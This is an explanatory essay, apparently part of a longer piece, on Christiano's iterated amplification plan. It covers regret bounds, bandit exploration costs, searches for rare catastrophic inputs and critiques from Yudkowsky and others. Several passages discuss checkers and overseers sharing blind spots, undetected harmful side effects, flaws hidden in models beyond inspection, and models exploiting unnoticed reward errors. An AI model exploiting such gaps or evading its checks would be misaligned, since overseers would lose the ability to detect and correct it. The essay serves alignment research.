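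The task may change over time, as long as a single model in the class would have done well throughout.

A regret bound can't establish that the class contains a good model. Christiano planned to support the assumption that it does partly by testing simple subtasks in advance. He also relied on the plan's goal of competing with AI systems that developers build without such precautions. He would assume that machine learning can do something with a large effect on the world, and argue that the subtasks needed to do the same thing safely aren't much harder. This guarantee is only conditional, but it doesn't require a theorem about everything a neural network can learn.

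### How many rounds would it take?

Training often provides a score only for the answer the model gave. Theorists call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't learn what the others would have paid.

One of Christiano's questioners looked up a regret bound for bandits in a survey that Christiano had cited. With d options, the total regret over T rounds is at most

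2√(T d log d).

Dividing by T gives an average regret of at most 2√(d log d / T), so the bound guarantees an average of at most 0.1 after 400 × d log d rounds. With 1,000 options, this is about 2.8 million rounds. With 2⁴⁰ options, it is about 10¹⁶, which would take nearly 400 years at a million rounds a second. The questioner assumed that d was the number of rules in the comparison class, which would have to be exponentially large. Training would then need an exponential number of evaluations before the bound became useful.

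Christiano replied that d has two roles in the formula. The d inside the logarithm is the number of rules, while the other d measures how hard it is to explore, and is at most the number of possible answers. An algorithm called Exp4 separates the two. If there are K possible answers and H rules, and the constant stays the same, an average regret of 0.1 takes

400 × K × log H rounds.

With 10 possible answers and 2⁴⁰ rules, that is about 111,000 rounds, and squaring the number of rules only doubles that number. But Exp4 keeps a weight for every rule, so the computation is still exponential. Christiano acknowledged that Exp4 was obviously not a good algorithm for this purpose.

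Separating the two roles also doesn't help if K is huge. An answer of only 40 bits has 2⁴⁰ possible values, and a paragraph of text has far more. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) describes how many attempts a learner can need in such cases. Suppose one action earns a reward and all the others earn nothing. A failed attempt rules out only the action tried, so finding the right one among 2⁴⁰ takes about 550 billion attempts on average. Even if each action is described by d features, and a simple formula predicts the rewards from those features to within a small error, the learner can still need a number of attempts exponential in d. This is because a d-dimensional space can contain exponentially many feature vectors that are almost perpendicular to one another, so trying one action reveals almost nothing about the rest.

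Christiano gave two reasons to expect better results in practice. The first was that the model could learn from demonstrations, because the developer can call Amplify(A) to get a good answer and train the model to imitate it before using rewards. The difficulty of exploration should then depend on the imitation's accuracy rather than the number of possible answers. This agrees with the later theorem by Foster and colleagues.

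His second reason was that exploration is manageable in many reinforcement learning problems, even very large ones, for various complicated reasons. He described the true bound as "kind of a problem-specific mess". Later work suggests that no general theory can cover every case. Hanneke and Yang looked for a theory of which classes of reward function a bandit learner can handle, and they prove in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* that for some classes the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle whether a suitable algorithm exists.

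*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of problems in which two attempts are always enough to find the best action. However, no efficient algorithm can work out which attempts to make, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. A regret bound with a small number of rounds therefore doesn't guarantee that training will be computationally feasible.

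Scoring answers also takes resources, and Christiano planned to score only a random selection of them. The same bound then applies to the scored answers. In the example with 1,000 options, a developer who scores 1% of answers needs 280 million training rounds to get 2.8 million scores.

Christiano didn't think the lack of a provable bound would stop his plan. A developer could see whether training was working, and nothing in this part of the plan would be trying to make it fail. This surprised the questioner, who had assumed from Christiano's talk of guarantees that the plan needed a proof. A method that works well in practice but has only an exponential bound might later be given a hard task, or changed circumstances might make many tasks harder to learn. The developer would then have to notice the problem and either pay for more training or switch to another method.

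Christiano has the stronger argument as long as the failure is visible. If a model can't find good answers, its scores stay low, and the developer can decide not to deploy it. But the developer can't tell from low scores how much more training the model needs, as the long flat stretches in parity learning show. A developer who depends on the plan to keep up with less cautious competitors could be in serious trouble if one subtask unexpectedly takes a thousand times as much computation.

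### What the bound allows after deployment

The questioner also suggested that if total regret can never exceed some limit, the developer might be able to have the learner incur nearly all of it during training, leaving little for after deployment. In the example with a trillion rules, a learner that has already made 40 mistakes will never make another.

Christiano agreed with the reasoning but considered the approach extremely infeasible. The developer would have to know the exact bound and find every possible mistake during training. A learner that has made five of its 40 possible mistakes can still make the other 35 after deployment, even if it has just answered a million questions correctly, because the bound limits only the total number of mistakes.

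A regret bound allows the kinds of input a system meets to change, so people sometimes describe it as immune to *distribution shift*. This applies only to a learner that continues to receive feedback and correct itself. Christiano said that a model trained for a while and then deployed could perform arbitrarily badly until it received corrective data. After a catastrophic failure, there may be no opportunity to provide that data.

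The questioner pointed out that if a model's regret is 1,000 below the provable limit, the model could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. Christiano answered that one would then need to run it 1,001 times to guarantee a good result, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. This is a reasonable answer for a task that the developer can safely repeat, but it doesn't help with a decision that has to be right the first time.

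Human feedback might also arrive too slowly. AI systems could think much faster than their human supervisors, so a developer might have to wait for corrections or continue without enough of them. Christiano accepted that any machine learning system could need new training data after deployment, and that a system without his precautions could get that data directly from the world. He hoped to reduce human involvement to very simple questions, or to remove it. He thought this would more likely than not succeed if iterated amplification worked at all.

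### Using average performance to look for rare failures

Christiano's plan relies on average performance only indirectly to prevent catastrophes. It uses a system that performs well on average to search for inputs on which a new model would behave dangerously. The developer can train the new model on any failures the search finds, then search again.

A deployed model that acts dangerously on 10% of inputs could cause a disaster, but if a search for dangerous inputs misses one 10% of the time, the developer can repeat the search. Three independent searches would all miss the input only 0.1% of the time, and six would all miss it about once in a million. Christiano called this the "magic" that a solution to robustness should provide, because it would turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one.

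The questioner pointed out that good average performance might hide a critical failure, since a checker could correctly assess every model in its training distribution except the one the developer was about to use. Christiano replied that about half of the checker's training would consist of repeated tests on that model, so a checker that kept failing on it would have poor average performance. Even if the checker were right about only 99% of the models that appear during training, the developer could stop changing a promising model and test it for much longer.

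This answers the objection about averages, but the checker's failures may still not be independent. If it doesn't recognise a certain kind of dangerous behaviour, it may miss that behaviour in every search. Training can't correct this unless something detects the failure and gives it a bad score. In Christiano's plan those scores come from Amplify(A), which may have the same blind spot. If it does, a small regret means only that the checker does well according to scores that overlook the danger.

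Christiano didn't claim to have solved this. He wanted to define the search so that a trained model could do it, and thought the plan would fail if no one could train a model to certify another as safe. KataGo's developers had an easier version of the problem, since anyone can tell when a Go program has lost, but new adversaries still beat the program after nine rounds of attack and defence.

Another commenter doubted that good average performance and the absence of catastrophes would be enough to make a system useful. A single wrong character can crash a program, so getting nearly every character right may not be enough. Copies of an AI system might also need to choose the same meeting place, so the value of one copy's choice would depend on the others' choices. Christiano replied that other AI systems trained by feedback would face similar difficulties. He would leave many of these difficulties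 to the overseer, who could penalise the first wrong character heavily if it mattered.

### The case for understanding the algorithm first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, disputed that training on a loss function produces a system that minimises it. He expected gradient descent to produce something that mostly did what the developer wanted but had "weird squiggles", meaning unusual inputs on which it behaved differently. He thought a powerful system would tend to find such inputs, because any plan that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one. He didn't think a feasible amount of extra computation would remove the squiggles.

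Christiano answered that the developer would train the system on the unusual inputs it generated, and keep doing so as they changed. He agreed that this wasn't enough if a tiny number of failures could be catastrophic. For those cases he wanted the model to stay well away from anything irreversible, which might be easier to learn than perfect behaviour. The Go results support Yudkowsky's view that unusual failures persist, but they don't test Christiano's hope, because Go has no safe option that a program could choose whenever it was unsure.

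In a separate exchange from that year, Yudkowsky gave an example of a harmful behaviour that a loss function may not detect. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send signals to mobile phones. Even a program with zero regret at solving the cube might have such side effects. Christiano wanted a smarter overseer, with access to the model's internal reasoning, to detect them. He said proof that this was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

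Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, then also at MIRI, argued instead that a high-stakes AI system should use principled algorithms that people understand before they build it. In their view, developers may be unable to correct a sufficiently capable system after switching it on. Without a satisfactory account of how the system should reason and make decisions, its design will probably contain mistakes, and even small ones could be disastrous. MIRI called its research on this problem *highly reliable agent design*. This concern also motivated Soares's interest in problems that would remain even with unlimited computing power.

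Yudkowsky compared iterated amplification to making an aeroplane by building birds and combining them into larger and larger flocks. He argued that this won't produce an aeroplane without an understanding of aerodynamics, and that anyone with that understanding can build one directly. Christiano's comparison was with a good encryption library, which takes work and several attempts to write but then lets people protect messages against faster computers by choosing longer keys. He thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that alignment methods would also keep working as AI systems grew, and he read Yudkowsky as more than 90% confident that they wouldn't.

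The two comparisons differ in how well they assume people understand the method at the start. Encryption scales because designers know how the computation needed for the best known attacks grows with key length. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how the computation needed to find a dangerous input grows with the size of a neural network. Under Christiano's plan, researchers would have to produce one through experiments on smaller systems, whose failures are survivable. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a complicated recursive scheme reliable in the limited time available.

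Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's research for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2017, also had doubts about principled design. He accepted that a deep understanding of how an AI system should reason would be valuable, but had low confidence that MIRI's work would apply to the systems people eventually built. He thought there was about a 75% chance that other research was more promising, especially work like Christiano's on AI systems that learn to reason from humans.

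Wei Dai replied that Christiano's approach might look more promising only because it was less mature and had received less criticism. Wei Dai estimated that people had discussed MIRI's approach online at least ten times as much. Some researchers had apparently examined Christiano's ideas without publishing their objections. This uneven criticism is a good reason to discount an early impression, but it doesn't show which approach would hold up under equal scrutiny.

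### Estimating rare behaviour from a network's weights

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center. To assess rare failures, its researchers try to estimate how a network will behave from its weights, instead of relying only on test inputs.

For example, suppose a single ReLU has two independent inputs that each follow a standard normal distribution, and its weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum also follows a standard normal distribution, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. We can therefore calculate, without running the unit, that its average output is about 0.40 and that its output exceeds 6 for about one in a billion inputs. A test on a million random inputs would almost certainly never produce an output that large.

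Large networks are much harder to analyse because the units in later layers depend on one another. An exact calculation is usually infeasible, so the researchers approximate how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. They treat quantities as independent unless they have found a reason to think otherwise. New information can overturn the resulting estimate, so it is weaker than a proof.

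In experiments published in 2024, the Center's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the chance that small transformers would produce particular rare outputs. One method fitted a distribution to the network's internal values and extended it to rarer cases. Another searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely, then corrected the estimate for that selection. Both did better than ordinary random sampling, and the search did best. These results are encouraging for Christiano's plan to search for failures, but less so for the hope of estimating how likely they are without a search.

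The Center has since aimed to match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation, using only the structure of the network. It has made more progress with random weights than with trained ones. Training gives the weights a structure that simple independence assumptions don't capture, and dangerous behaviour could depend on that structure. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can also hide a flaw in certain kinds of model so well that no efficient inspection will find it.

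Even a reliable estimate would provide a guarantee before deployment but not before training, because the developer needs the trained weights to calculate it. It would also apply only to a stated distribution of inputs, so it would offer little protection against an adversary who can make rare inputs common.

### Lower bounds for alignment

Aran Nayebi presented lower bounds for alignment itself at AAAI 2026, an AI conference. In his model, N agents, including people and AI systems, exchange messages about M objectives. They have to continue until their estimates of each objective differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ. He proved that in the hardest cases the number of bits they exchange must be at least of the order of

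M × N² × log(1/ε).

This limit comes from communication, so faster computers don't remove it. Suppose one person and one AI system must agree on 1,000 objectives to within 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, or roughly a page of text. With a million agents and a million objectives, it gives more than 10¹⁸ bits. The bound is therefore a strong argument against trying to make an AI system agree with everyone about everything, but a weak one against aligning it with a few people on a limited set of goals. It is also a worst-case bound, and real preferences might have a structure that makes agreement easier.

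Nayebi's analysis of sampling is closer to Christiano's problem. A limited number of samples from a large set of possible situations will cover the rare, harmful ones poorly. For example, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in a million inputs. A model can then exploit unnoticed errors in its reward. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where a failure would do the most damage. The developer then has to identify those situations in advance or, as Christiano proposed, train a system to find them.
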